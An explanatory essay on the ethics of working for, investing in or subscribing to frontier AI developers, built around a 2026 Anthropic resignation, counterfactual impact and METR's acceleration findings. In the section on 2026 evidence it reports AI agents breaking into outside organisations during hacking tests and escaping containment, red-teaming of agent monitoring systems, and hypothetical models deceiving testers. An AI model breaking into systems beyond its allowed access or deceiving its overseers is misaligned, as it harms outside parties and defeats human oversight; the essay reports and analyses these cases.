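# Working for, investing in or supporting an AI developer: personal decisions and institutional impact

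## AI developers, the choices people face and the questions to keep apart

AI developers are the companies that build the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Some people who work for these companies, own their shares or pay for their products also think the technology may do enormous harm. They have to decide what to do about that, and others judge their decisions. In September 2026, several researchers at Anthropic publicly agreed about the danger but made opposite personal decisions.

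On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Coxon had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were racing towards superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at almost everything. Hindustan Times' *Who are Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger?* quotes the thread at length. Coxon wrote that many staff at OpenAI have not taken in what is at stake, while staff at Anthropic understand it well but believe that nobody else will act responsibly and that they must therefore reach superintelligence first.

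Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. (Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what its makers intend.) Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10 percent, and said that Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and is not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's Cognitive Oversight team, posted his own thread, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Writing in a personal capacity, Marks said that developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, but carry on because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible rivals. He said he works at Anthropic because he hopes his safety research will make the worst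 outcomes less likely.

However, neither Hubinger nor Marks repeated the charge that Anthropic acts irresponsibly. Hubinger wrote that the company is trying its best and that the risk from present models is low. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Joe Benton, another safety researcher at Anthropic, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Coxon's view of his former employer was milder than his thread suggests. In a WIRED interview summarised in *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026), he called Anthropic "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI and said he did not think it was cutting corners on safety at present. He feared what competition would push it to do later.

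Outsiders cannot easily check any of this. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) mentions critics who suspect the companies of hyping their products to raise their valuations, and its editors concede that warnings this vague are impossible to validate. The belief is not limited to one company. In a 2022 survey that Nolan cites, the typical machine-learning researcher put a 5 percent chance on AI causing human extinction or something similarly severe. This evidence does not establish that 5 or 10 percent is the right number, but it makes it reasonable to take the belief as sincere and ask what follows for someone who holds it.

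### What an AI developer does and how it pays people

Building a model starts with pretraining, which Crowdfund Insider's *Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Resigns, Warning Labs Are Racing Toward Uncontrollable AI* describes as feeding models enormous datasets to raise raw capability. Further training then shapes how the model behaves, staff test it, and the company sells access. Anthropic charges mainly by use. Its revenue rose from $41 million in 2023 to $4.59 billion in 2025 and $16.29 billion in the first half of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*. Computing is the main expense. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* puts the company's long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. Customers and investors pay for the computers engineers use to train the next model, so a subscriber or a shareholder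 faces some of the same questions as an engineer.

Capabilities work mainly makes AI models more powerful or the company more successful. Coxon's pretraining research is a clear example. Safety work aims to reduce the chance that models cause serious harm. Hubinger's team, for example, looks for ways Anthropic's own alignment methods could fail. Some work fits both categories, since a method that makes a model follow its users' intentions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. The distinction still matters for understanding the events of September, because Coxon left a capabilities job while Hubinger and Marks stayed in safety jobs. Their positions differed, so someone could consistently think that Coxon was right to leave and Marks was right to stay.

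Developers pay many of their staff partly in equity, an ownership stake in the company. A stock option is a right to buy a share at a price agreed in advance, the exercise price, and the holder gains whatever the share is worth above that. A restricted stock unit is a promise to give the employee a share once they have met certain conditions, usually length of service. Equity "vests" when the employee has served long enough to keep it.

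Employees' stock options can be worth very large sums. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* cites an average exercise price of $2.89 from Anthropic's October 2026 filing. At the $74 listing price that Mint assumes, the average option would bring its holder $71.11 before tax. The company valued all outstanding options at $98.2 billion as of 30 June 2026, and about half of that had vested. An average per employee would be misleading because nobody outside the company knows how the total is divided among the staff, whose number grew from about 940 at the end of 2024 to 5,300 in September 2026. Holders also have to wait for some of the money, since eligible staff may transfer only up to 10 percent of their covered securities from the first day of trading and a further 35 percent after the company publishes its annual results.

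An employee with equity has a financial reason to want the company to grow, which can bias their judgement about whether it should. Leaving before equity vests also means giving it up. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports Coxon's statement that he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. That makes it hard to accuse him of talking up Anthropic's value for his own gain, although he still holds equity in OpenAI. The timing of his departure is evidence about his motives, but not about the accuracy of his forecast.

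Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors must weigh other things besides profit. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a company files with the US regulator before it offers shares to the public, lists what the directors have to balance:

- the financial interests of stockholders;
- the best interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects;
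- the purpose in its charter, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity".

Under a duty to balance, the board decides how much revenue to give up for how much safety, so its membership matters a great deal. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, can generally elect a majority of the directors, but the founders hold a single special share that carries 50.1 percent of the votes on most other matters. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Trust. The arrangement is also new at this scale. Anthropic ended its first day of trading, in November 2026, with a market value of $1.75 trillion, and the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* notes that the few other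 public benefit corporations on the stock market are far smaller. An applicant or investor can learn from the legal form what the directors have to consider, but not whether the company does more good than harm.

### Four questions

People who argue about working for or backing an AI developer are often arguing about different things. At least four questions are in play.

1. **Does the company do more harm than good?** For example: would the world be safer if Anthropic's founders had stayed at OpenAI?
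2. **Should this person join, invest or buy?** For example: should a physicist with an offer from Google DeepMind take it, or stay at her university?
3. **Would doing so make the person share in a wrong?** For example: if a developer releases a model that its own testers judged unsafe, does the engineer who trained it share in that wrong?
4. **Does the person deserve blame or praise?** For example: should people admire Coxon for giving up his shares?

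Whether a developer does good overall does not always settle whether a person should work there. If a developer is net harmful, meaning that its harms outweigh its benefits, a safety researcher might still do right to join if they would catch a dangerous flaw that everyone else had missed. A person should probably refuse a job that involves hiding test results from a regulator, even if the developer does a great deal of good.

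Complicity, the philosophical term for sharing in a wrong, is another separate question. An accountant who discovers that her firm is a fraud might keep processing its payments for a month while she collects evidence for the police. She contributes to the fraud during that month, but many people would say she acts rightly. Blame depends on still other facts. A new employee who joined because a recruiter lied about the company's safety record may have made a bad choice without being at fault.

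Coxon's remarks look less puzzling when the questions are kept apart. Anthropic can be the more responsible of two companies and still do more harm than good, and neither judgement settles whether a pretraining researcher should stay. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further than his employees, saying "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him" (quoted in paddo, 2026). The remaining disagreement is partly about facts, although *I Agree With Jacob* concludes that it never was. Coxon wrote that he was optimistic about coordination between developers and thought that agreements to slow down had become more viable, while Anthropic's staff, as he described them, believe that no one else will act responsibly. Whether rivals would slow down if Anthropic did is a question of fact, and a person's answer could decide whether staying in the race looks reckless or necessary.

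### Consequences, constraints and blame

The consequences of an act are the difference it makes. To find them, one compares what happens if a person does it with the counterfactual, which is what would have happened if the person had acted otherwise. Since nobody knows the outcomes beforehand, the usual method is to multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. Say a researcher thinks that by joining a developer she has a 2 percent chance of preventing an accident that would kill 1,000 people, and a 1 percent chance of speeding up a product that kills 500. With invented numbers like these the sum is easy:

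0.02 × 1,000 − 0.01 × 500 = 20 − 5 = 15

She can expect to save 15 more lives by joining than by staying where she is. If only consequences mattered, she should join, unless some third option would save more.

Many people think that other things matter too, such as constraints, which are moral limits on what one may do even when crossing them would have the best results. The standard example is a surgeon who could kill one healthy patient and use the organs to save five others. Almost everyone thinks the surgeon must not do it, even though four more people would be alive at the end. In an AI company, the constraint might be against falsifying a safety test, even if a tester who reported honestly would lose a post in which he could prevent something worse. Some philosophers treat constraints as absolute, while others think they can be overridden when enough is at stake. This disagreement matters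 a good deal in the debate about AI, where the stakes may include human extinction.

Coxon's thread contains both kinds of objection. He wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed would require extraordinary confidence that no better path exists, which is an objection about consequences and alternatives. He also wrote that the gamble "should not be launched from a private company's Slack" (Slack is an office messaging program). This second objection is about who has the right to impose such a risk on everyone else, and it could hold even if the odds were good. Marks justifies his own job by its consequences, since he hopes to make extinction less likely. Someone who accepts the objection about rights could agree that his work will do that and still ask whether it helps a company do something it has no right to do.

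An act is wrong if the person should not do it, whereas a person is blameworthy if others can fairly hold them at fault. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the pharmacist mislabelled the bottle has acted wrongly, but she is not to blame if she had no way of knowing. Ignorance, pressure and lack of alternatives can all excuse a person to some degree without making the act right. Conversely, a man who joins an AI developer purely to get rich, caring nothing about the danger, may happen to prevent a disaster there, but few people would praise him for his choice.

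The word "should" also needs care, because saying that a researcher may leave is a weaker claim than saying that she must. If Coxon was free to stay but gave up his equity anyway, he did more than morality required, which is a common reason for praising someone. If he was obliged to leave, then colleagues doing the same work are obliged to leave too, unless they can explain why the obligation doesn't apply to them.

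### Five people

Five invented people have dealings with the same large AI developer. All of them believe that it may do great harm.

The engineer works on pretraining, as Coxon did, and each model she helps train is more capable than the last. She has a high salary and stock options that vest over four years. The company has a long list of applicants for her job.

The safety researcher at the same company tests whether models deceive the people who oversee them. His results have twice delayed a release. The company also points to his team when customers and politicians ask whether it takes the danger seriously, so his work protects both the public and the company's reputation.

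The cook makes lunch for both of them. She earns an ordinary wage, owns no equity and could earn about the same in a hospital kitchen. Nobody would call her job capabilities work like the engineer's, but the engineer gets back to her desk sooner because the food is good.

The shareholder is a retired teacher who bought ten shares through a broker after the company went public. Each share gives him one vote, but the founders can outvote all the ordinary shareholders combined on most matters, as they can at Anthropic. He would like the shares to pay for his grandchildren's education.

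The subscriber translates technical manuals and pays $20 a month for the company's chatbot, which saves her several hours a week. Her $240 a year is tiny compared with the revenue of a company like Anthropic, which Mint reports took in $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. Financial Express reports that about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in that period came from its five largest customers.

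Most people would excuse the cook sooner than the engineer. But if one of those applicants would do the engineer's job nearly as well, her leaving might change very little. In that case, the difference she makes to what the company does can't be the whole reason people judge her more harshly.

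## What it means for an AI developer to do more harm than good

Anyone who says that Anthropic does more harm than good is comparing the actual world with one in which Anthropic doesn't exist, whether or not they have worked out what that other world looks like. If Anthropic's seven founders had stayed at OpenAI, for example, some of Anthropic's current employees would be at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, others would be at universities, and a few might never have gone into AI. Anthropic's investors would have put their money into other companies, and its customers would probably be paying for a different chatbot.

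A developer's institutional impact is the expected value of the world with the company in it, minus the expected value of the world without it:

impact = E(world with the company) − E(world without the company)

E stands for expected value, the same probability-weighted sum one would use to compare two job offers. If the result is negative, the company is net harmful. Most of the difficulty is in estimating the baseline, the imagined world without the company, because nobody can observe it.

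A baseline also needs a date. If nobody had founded Anthropic in 2021, its research might not exist. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, its models and trained staff would still exist, and a rival could try to buy the models and hire the staff. So someone could think founding the company was a mistake but closing it now would make things worse.

### A worked example

This hypothetical example considers only the chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. If a particular AI developer exists, that chance is 20 percent, with 4 percentage points coming from its own models and 16 from other developers' models. If the company doesn't exist, the chance is 21 percent, all of it from other developers.

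21 − (16 + 4) = 1

The company adds 4 percentage points to the total risk but takes 5 points off the risk from everyone else, perhaps because other developers copy its safety tests. With about 8 billion people alive, the net reduction of one point saves 80 million lives in expectation. The company is therefore net beneficial on this count, even though there is a 1 in 25 chance that it kills everybody.

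People use the word "harmful" for several different quantities here:

- The harm a company causes is the damage its actions actually bring about. The invented company has caused no catastrophe so far.
- The risk it imposes is the chance of harm that runs through its own models, which is 4 percentage points.
- Its net impact is the difference between the worlds with and without it, which is a reduction of 1 point.
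- The marginal effect of growth is the difference made by the company becoming slightly larger.

The marginal effect can have the opposite sign from the net impact. Suppose the total risk would be 21 percent without the company, 19 percent if it were half its size, and 20 percent at full size, because a small developer is enough to set an example and further growth mainly makes AI progress faster. The company then reduces risk overall, but growing from half size to full size has increased it. Someone deciding whether to help the company expand needs to know the effect of growth, and comparing the company with no company at all could mislead them.

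The 21 percent figure depended on an assumption about where everyone would go. The table keeps the figure for the world with the company at 20 percent and changes only the baseline.

| What happens without the company | Risk without it | What the company does to the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Staff, investors and customers move to a less careful rival | 21% | Lowers it by 1 point |
| Most staff go to universities and nonprofits, and investors put their money outside AI | 18% | Raises it by 2 points |
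| The company closes with a public warning, and governments respond by limiting training | 15% | Raises it by 5 points |
| The company closes and sells its models and computers to the least careful rival | 23% | Lowers it by 3 points |

Someone unsure whether the baseline is 21 or 18 percent can take a weighted average. If *p* is the probability that everyone moves to the careless rival, the expected risk without the company is 18 + 3*p* percent, which equals the 20 percent risk with the company when *p* is two-thirds. Someone who thinks the move is 70 percent likely should therefore judge the company beneficial, and someone who thinks it is 60 percent likely should judge it harmful, even if they agree about everything the company has done.

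The combined impact of several developers can also be larger than the sum of their individual impacts. Suppose there are two developers, and either would build the same dangerous model without the other. The risk is 20 percent if one or both exist and 5 percent if neither does. Removing just one leaves the risk unchanged, so each has an impact of zero, yet together they raise the risk by 15 points. According to thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*, Anthropic's August 2026 report covers both the absolute risk from its models and the risk they add given that other developers exist. If every developer relied on the added risk alone, each could truthfully call its own contribution small while the industry as a whole did enormous damage.

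Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in 2025, compared the AI landscape with and without Anthropic and felt worse about the one without it. His main reason was that a leading developer can do useful things that few others can, and that Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. He thought this outweighed the company's contribution to racing and faster AI progress. He also thinks Anthropic has a serious chance of causing human extinction or playing an important part in it, which is consistent with preferring a world that includes the company, as the invented example shows.

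Carlsmith warned that his comparison has to account for what all of Anthropic's current staff would be doing instead. The company employs so many people who care about safety that simply imagining the world without it is misleading. He was less sure of the answer than he wanted to be, and did not think his own decision to join depended on it. His judgement is an intuition from someone who was about to take a job there, so it shouldn't count for much as evidence. His warnings are more useful, because they identify what a better estimate would have to include.

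### Present harms and benefits

AI models already do good and harm in medicine, employment and war, and a developer's institutional impact includes all of these effects. Here too, we have to subtract what would have happened without the developer. Suppose its model speeds up medical research enough to save 20,000 lives a year, and a rival would have released an equally good model six months later. The developer's own contribution is then about 10,000 lives, the number saved during its head start. The job losses it is responsible for shrink in the same way, since an illustrator who loses her work to its model would have lost it to the rival's six months later.

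The net effect of military use is harder to measure. If a developer refuses to let an army use its model to choose targets, the army may buy a less accurate one from a competitor and kill more civilians by mistake, or the refusal may delay the use of AI in targeting for years. Some of the possible harm is also political, because better surveillance gives a government more power over its own citizens, and there is no obvious way to weigh that against lives lost or saved.

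These effects look small beside the catastrophe figures. A change of one hundredth of a percentage point in the risk of extinction is worth 800,000 lives in expectation, or 80 times the benefit from the medical head start. However, nobody can estimate a company's effect on extinction risk that precisely. If someone thinks the company is equally likely to raise or lower that risk by the same amount, the two possibilities cancel out, and their judgement of the company would depend on its effects on drugs, jobs and weapons.

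### How a careful developer could help

People who defend a safety-minded developer usually start by arguing that its rivals copy its safety practices. In 2023 Anthropic published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which set out the safeguards it would need as its models became more capable. The careers charity 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), thinks this policy influenced OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, which followed within about a year. By February 2025 Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and xAI had published safety policies too, according to a list kept by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

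But METR was also promoting such policies in September 2023, so other companies might have adopted them without Anthropic's example. The timing still suggests that Anthropic deserves some credit for their spread. Rivals can also copy a company that lowers its standards. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, so a rival that copies the new version promises less than one that copied the old. The revision weakens the case that Anthropic's example will keep raising standards at other companies. It does not show that the company is net harmful, because without Anthropic the pledge might never have existed.

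A leading developer can also study the newest models before anyone else. 80,000 Hours points out that researchers inside these companies have more computing power, better information and stronger collaborators than they would outside. Outsiders can do some of this work if a company lets them in. In 2026 METR staff spent three weeks attacking the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. They later spent another three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a colleague from the nonprofit Redwood Research, and they found new weaknesses at both companies. Independent research on frontier models can therefore happen at a developer that people consider less cautious, so a world without Anthropic would lose only part of this research.

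Some safety research is also capabilities work. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and further training makes highly rated answers more likely. 80,000 Hours guesses that a lot of alignment research reduces risk on balance even when it speeds up the field, but admits that people disagree strongly about which research does.

Defenders also value the warnings a developer can give. A company that calls its own product dangerous seems to speak against its interests, and it has seen evidence that outsiders haven't. Critics reply, as the Los Angeles Times notes, that Anthropic describes a catastrophe and then offers itself as the solution. The filing for Anthropic's share sale has 93 pages of risk factors, including "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". That is weak evidence of candour, since any company selling shares has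 a legal reason to list whatever might go wrong. A warning is more convincing when the company also acts against its interests, for example by delaying a product or publicly admitting that an earlier statement was too optimistic.

### How it could do harm anyway

The simplest argument against all the leading developers is that they make dangerous models arrive sooner, leaving everyone less time to prepare. 80,000 Hours calls this argument "very powerful". It thinks the overwhelming majority of jobs at these companies speed up the arrival of dangerous models, including jobs in sales and marketing, because a more successful company can pay for more research.

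One reply is that slower progress now could mean a more sudden jump later. If developers stopped training larger models for five years while factories kept making chips, they would have far more chips to use when training resumed. Researchers call this a hardware overhang. Models could then improve in months by as much as they would otherwise have improved over several years, and safety researchers would have little time to study the models in between. The strength of this reply depends on who is paying for the chips. Anthropic's computing commitments are enormous, so without customers like Anthropic the factories might well build fewer chips.

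A new developer can also intensify competition. If Anthropic releases a better model in March, OpenAI may shorten its own tests to catch up by April. OpenAI and Google would probably be racing each other without Anthropic, as its defenders can point out, but a third competitor can still make a difference, because three companies whose models are a month apart may cut more corners than two whose models are a year apart.

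Competing developers can also propose a joint slowdown. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) supported Dario Amodei's call in September for a slower pace, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia and President Trump opposed it. The three developers would probably not have responded to the same appeal from a charity. However, a developer can voice support for a slowdown without slowing its own work.

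A developer also affects where safety researchers work and how safety research is funded. Researchers who join Anthropic are not working at a university, a government institute or a nonprofit, and people who all work in one place may come to share its blind spots. Defenders can reply that these researchers have better equipment and more colleagues working on the same problems, and that the company's success will pay for safety work elsewhere. The founders say they will give away 80 percent of their equity, although nothing obliges them to, and the company has pledged at least 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund. At Anthropic's first-day market value, 5 percent of the company would be $87.5 billion. By comparison, METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months of 2026. Even a small part of the fund could transform organisations like METR, but much of the money may arrive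 after the most dangerous models do.

Finally, a careful developer may make building advanced AI look respectable. A politician who hears that worried scientists are building it might conclude that it can't be so dangerous. But the same scientists may also persuade her to take the danger seriously when she would have ignored an activist. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, and it could easily differ between politicians.

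The balance of these arguments varies by company. It is especially hard to judge what would have happened without OpenAI, because Anthropic's founders came from there and Anthropic might not exist either. OpenAI's record also counts against the claim that developers supply honest warnings. Until May 2024, it used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise it, as 80,000 Hours recounts, and it stopped only after a public outcry. Google would almost certainly be doing AI research without Google DeepMind, so closing the division might change little.

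Meta has published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of several of its models. This lets independent researchers examine the models closely, but Meta can't withdraw the weights if someone finds a dangerous use. xAI started in 2023, when there were already several strong competitors. Its defenders can argue that other developers would move almost as fast without it, but by the same reasoning it deserves little credit for the benefits of AI.

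### Evidence from 2026

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) assesses how much Anthropic's models are speeding up the research and development (R&D) of their successors, so it bears directly on the charge of acceleration. METR's researchers spent about 11 weeks with internal data and interviewed around 15 staff members.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main results. METR used an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025 Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall judgement is a little looser. It thinks that Anthropic is improving its models at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that the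 cause is not faster growth in the computing power used for training, and thinks that AI's help with research probably accounts for most of the speed-up.

This fits Anthropic's own account in *When AI builds itself*, which claims that Claude can match or beat skilled people at running a well-specified experiment but is much weaker at choosing which goals to pursue.

There are good reasons not to rely too heavily on the exact number. In *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Chan and Huamani report METR's caveat that the speed-up may apply only to tasks that a computer can grade, not to messier work. Anthropic may also have understated its earlier progress, which would make its recent progress look larger. The Indian Express reports that staff who use the best internal model say they are about 12 times as productive, but that figure comes from informal polls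 and interviews, and METR's estimate of the company's pace is far lower.

Readers also can't check most of METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR takes no payment from developers, although they give it free access to their models.

The study supports a higher estimate of the risk Anthropic imposes. If models improve twice as fast, there is half as much time between the first sign of a dangerous ability and the arrival of a model that fully has it. The study provides much less evidence about what would happen without Anthropic, because METR studied no other developer in this way. OpenAI says it is making strong progress towards building an AI researcher by March 2028. If its models are speeding up its research by a similar amount, much of the same acceleration would be happening without Anthropic.

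Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote that publishing the redacted details would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He also called the details commercially sensitive, so the company had a business reason to keep them secret. But if he is right that they would help others go faster, Anthropic's effect on how fast the whole field moves depends partly on how well it keeps its secrets, and some of its researchers will eventually leave for rivals.

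Amodei and METR judged Anthropic's pace against different baselines, and neither baseline was a world without the company. Amodei told CNBC, in remarks the Los Angeles Times quotes, that Anthropic used to drive at 60 miles an hour, could now drive at 200, and might choose 90 to work out how to do it safely. He was comparing the company's pace with the fastest it could go, so 90 counts as holding back. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and by that standard 90 is half as fast again as last year.

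In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold the company had set as an early warning. METR also said that the public version of Anthropic's report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

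This is a reason not to rely on a developer's own account of its risks. To its credit, Anthropic gave METR the access that made the criticism possible and let METR publish it in the same month that the company sold its shares. An unscrupulous company would have done neither. Anthropic's defenders had hoped it would be open even when that could hurt the company, and they can fairly call this an example, although the company still decided which evidence the public could see.

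The summer's intrusions are evidence that AI developers have already caused harm. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking ability. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three outside organisations during its own tests. Both companies failed to contain models they were testing, which should raise anyone's estimate of the risk each imposes. But the incidents are a poor guide to which company is worse, because a developer that runs more tests and examines the results more closely will find more incidents. They also don't settle whether either company does more harm than good, since another developer's agents might have done the same thing later with nobody watching.

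OpenAI paused some of its training in August and again in September. The pauses show that a developer can stop work even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage, which makes it harder to argue that only Anthropic would. But OpenAI acted after things had gone wrong, and a short pause at one company may do little to reduce total risk if its competitors carry on. Estimating the effect would require knowing what OpenAI fixed during the pauses and whether any rival used the time to get ahead.

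Independent groups also publish scorecards that grade developers on their safety practices. The grades can help someone with two job offers see which company tests its models more thoroughly or publishes more about them. They cannot show that a company is good for the world, because graders compare developers with one another or with a list of good practices. In the invented example, a company with the best safety record in the industry would still raise total risk by 2 points if most of its staff would otherwise have gone to universities and nonprofits.

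## Whether it can be right to join a company one judges harmful

Suppose someone has weighed up the evidence and decided that a particular AI developer does more harm than good. It may seem obvious that they shouldn't work there. The argument usually goes like this:

1. The company is net harmful.
2. Anyone who works there adds to what the company does.
3. Nobody should knowingly add to a net harm.
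4. Therefore nobody should work there.

Joe Rogero defends something close to this conclusion. He works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence. In June 2025 he wrote that he always says no when promising software engineers ask him whether to join a frontier developer. He thinks these companies mainly produce research that brings superhuman machines closer, and that none of them is on track to make such machines safe.

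The judgment that a company is net harmful is about the company as a whole, but a job applicant affects only whether it has one more employee. If a developer did most of its damage five years ago by starting a race, for example, hiring more security staff now could still make the world safer.

It is also true only in a loose sense that anyone who works there adds to what the company does. Suppose a company with 1,000 employees raises the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, so that an average employee accounts for 0.002 points. A security engineer there makes it harder for criminals to steal the company's models, which lowers the risk by 0.01 points. Even if she also adds an average employee's share of the harm by helping the company succeed, her overall effect on the risk is a reduction:

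0.002 − 0.01 = −0.008 points

80,000 Hours' *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job* discusses a famous counterexample to the rule against knowingly adding to a net harm. Oskar Schindler ran munitions factories for the Nazis, but he used the money to protect 1,200 of his Jewish workers and deliberately mismanaged production to reduce output. A defender of the rule could say that Schindler reduced harm on balance, so the rule never applied to him. But then the rule forbids only making things worse overall, and it no longer rules out every job at a harmful company.

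If a company does more harm than good and most jobs there contribute to its work, an applicant should still assume that the job on offer does too, unless they have good evidence otherwise.

Rogero thinks safety jobs are rarely different, because most safety work at these companies makes the next model easier to sell or gives the company an excuse to build it. If he is right, the security engineer's 0.002 should be larger and her 0.01 smaller. One objection is that a developer without alignment researchers couldn't use alignment research done elsewhere. Rogero replied that if outsiders wrote a good enough manual, the company's other engineers could probably follow it. That seems optimistic, since nobody has written such a manual and the methods would have to work on models that outsiders can't examine. Rogero supports many kinds of alignment work, so his disagreement with people like Hubinger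 is partly about where to do it.

### Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic

When Joe Carlsmith explained his move to Anthropic in November 2025, he said he was going to help write the document that describes the character and values Claude should have. He thought this might be the best way for him to help with the arrival of advanced AI, but he was not confident. His serious doubt about the job was that an AI that kills everyone will probably be disobeying its instructions, in which case better instructions won't help much.

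Carlsmith says that, as a first approximation, an employee strengthens whatever direction the institution is already taking, so someone who joins a net harmful institution should expect to do harm. However, he thinks a particular person's work can do enough good to outweigh that harm. He thinks Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, two safety researchers at Anthropic, are probably right to work there. He also knows people working on safety at institutions he considers much more likely than Anthropic to be net harmful, and he thinks they are right to be there too. Anthropic's net impact, which he thinks is probably positive, therefore does not settle for him whether to work there.

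His examples are people he knows and respects, and he presents his view of them as an intuition, so a reader who has never met them has little reason to share it. But the logical point holds without the examples, because one person's effect can differ from the average effect of their colleagues.

Carlsmith writes that no developer has an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that the medical and economic benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of extinction. He thinks that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would allow Anthropic or its rivals to do what they are doing. He doesn't conclude that Anthropic should shut down on its own today. But he can imagine a time when it should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would.

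He considered several other objections, including what his joining would signal and how equity might bias him. One was that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety. He called this a real concern and said he was mostly accepting it. Another was that the company might restrict what he could say. He agreed with Anthropic that he would need its approval only for writing about his work there, and he said that being unable to write as much as he wanted would be a strong reason to leave. He hoped that if he came to think joining was a mistake, he would just admit it and leave.

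A critic replied that Carlsmith had ignored the obvious option of working against the companies from outside, for example by lobbying for a treaty that would restrain Anthropic and all its competitors, or by explaining the danger to the public and to other academics. The charge of omission is unfair, because Carlsmith did discuss restraining AI development from outside. He replied that somebody has to use the time a pause provides to work out how to make AI safe, and that people inside a developer can also promote restraint, for instance by publishing credible evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

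The criticism is stronger as a point about Carlsmith's own career. Someone can accept both replies and still think that a philosopher who writes well for the public would do more good by campaigning for a treaty than by writing instructions for Claude. Carlsmith said much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his reasoning on that question. So readers can't tell whether he made the right choice, even if they agree with everything he wrote about companies and roles.

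### Good companies with harmful jobs

Not every job at a beneficial company is beneficial either, since a company can do more good than harm while some of its staff make it worse. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

| | A job that reduces risk | A job that adds to risk |
|---|---|---|
| The company is net beneficial | A researcher discovers that a model deceives its testers, and the company delays the release | An engineer speeds up training so much that the safety team has no time to test the model |
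| The company is net harmful | A security engineer stops criminals from stealing a dangerous model | A salesperson wins the contract that pays for an even more dangerous model |

The company still matters, because it changes how much evidence an applicant needs before taking a job. 80,000 Hours thinks that protecting powerful models from theft is probably good however responsible the company is, but that the value of a communications job depends heavily on whether the company deserves to succeed. It recommends avoiding business, marketing, fundraising and sales jobs, and research that mainly makes models more powerful, unless the applicant trusts the company's leaders enough to "feel awesome" about it as a force for good. By that standard, someone who believes a company does more harm than good should not sell its products.

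Jobs are harder to sort into the two columns than the table suggests. When 80,000 Hours updated its advice in August 2024, it thought that training larger models on more data contributed most to acceleration, and that adapting finished models for particular uses contributed less. METR's October 2026 study is a reason to revisit that ranking, because it attributes most of Anthropic's recent speed-up to AI's help with research. An engineer who adapts a finished model to run experiments for her colleagues may now speed up progress more than one who helps train a slightly larger model.

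A job that qualifies as an exception can also stop being one after somebody has accepted it. 80,000 Hours has heard of companies encouraging people who applied for safety roles to try out for different ones. An applicant who is relying on the role being an exception should ask who can reassign them, and decide beforehand what they would do if they were reassigned.

### Whether good expected effects are enough

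Even if joining the company would reduce harm on balance, someone who believes in moral constraints will also care how the harm is reduced. They would say that a surgeon who kills one patient to save five acts wrongly, even though this reduces harm on balance.

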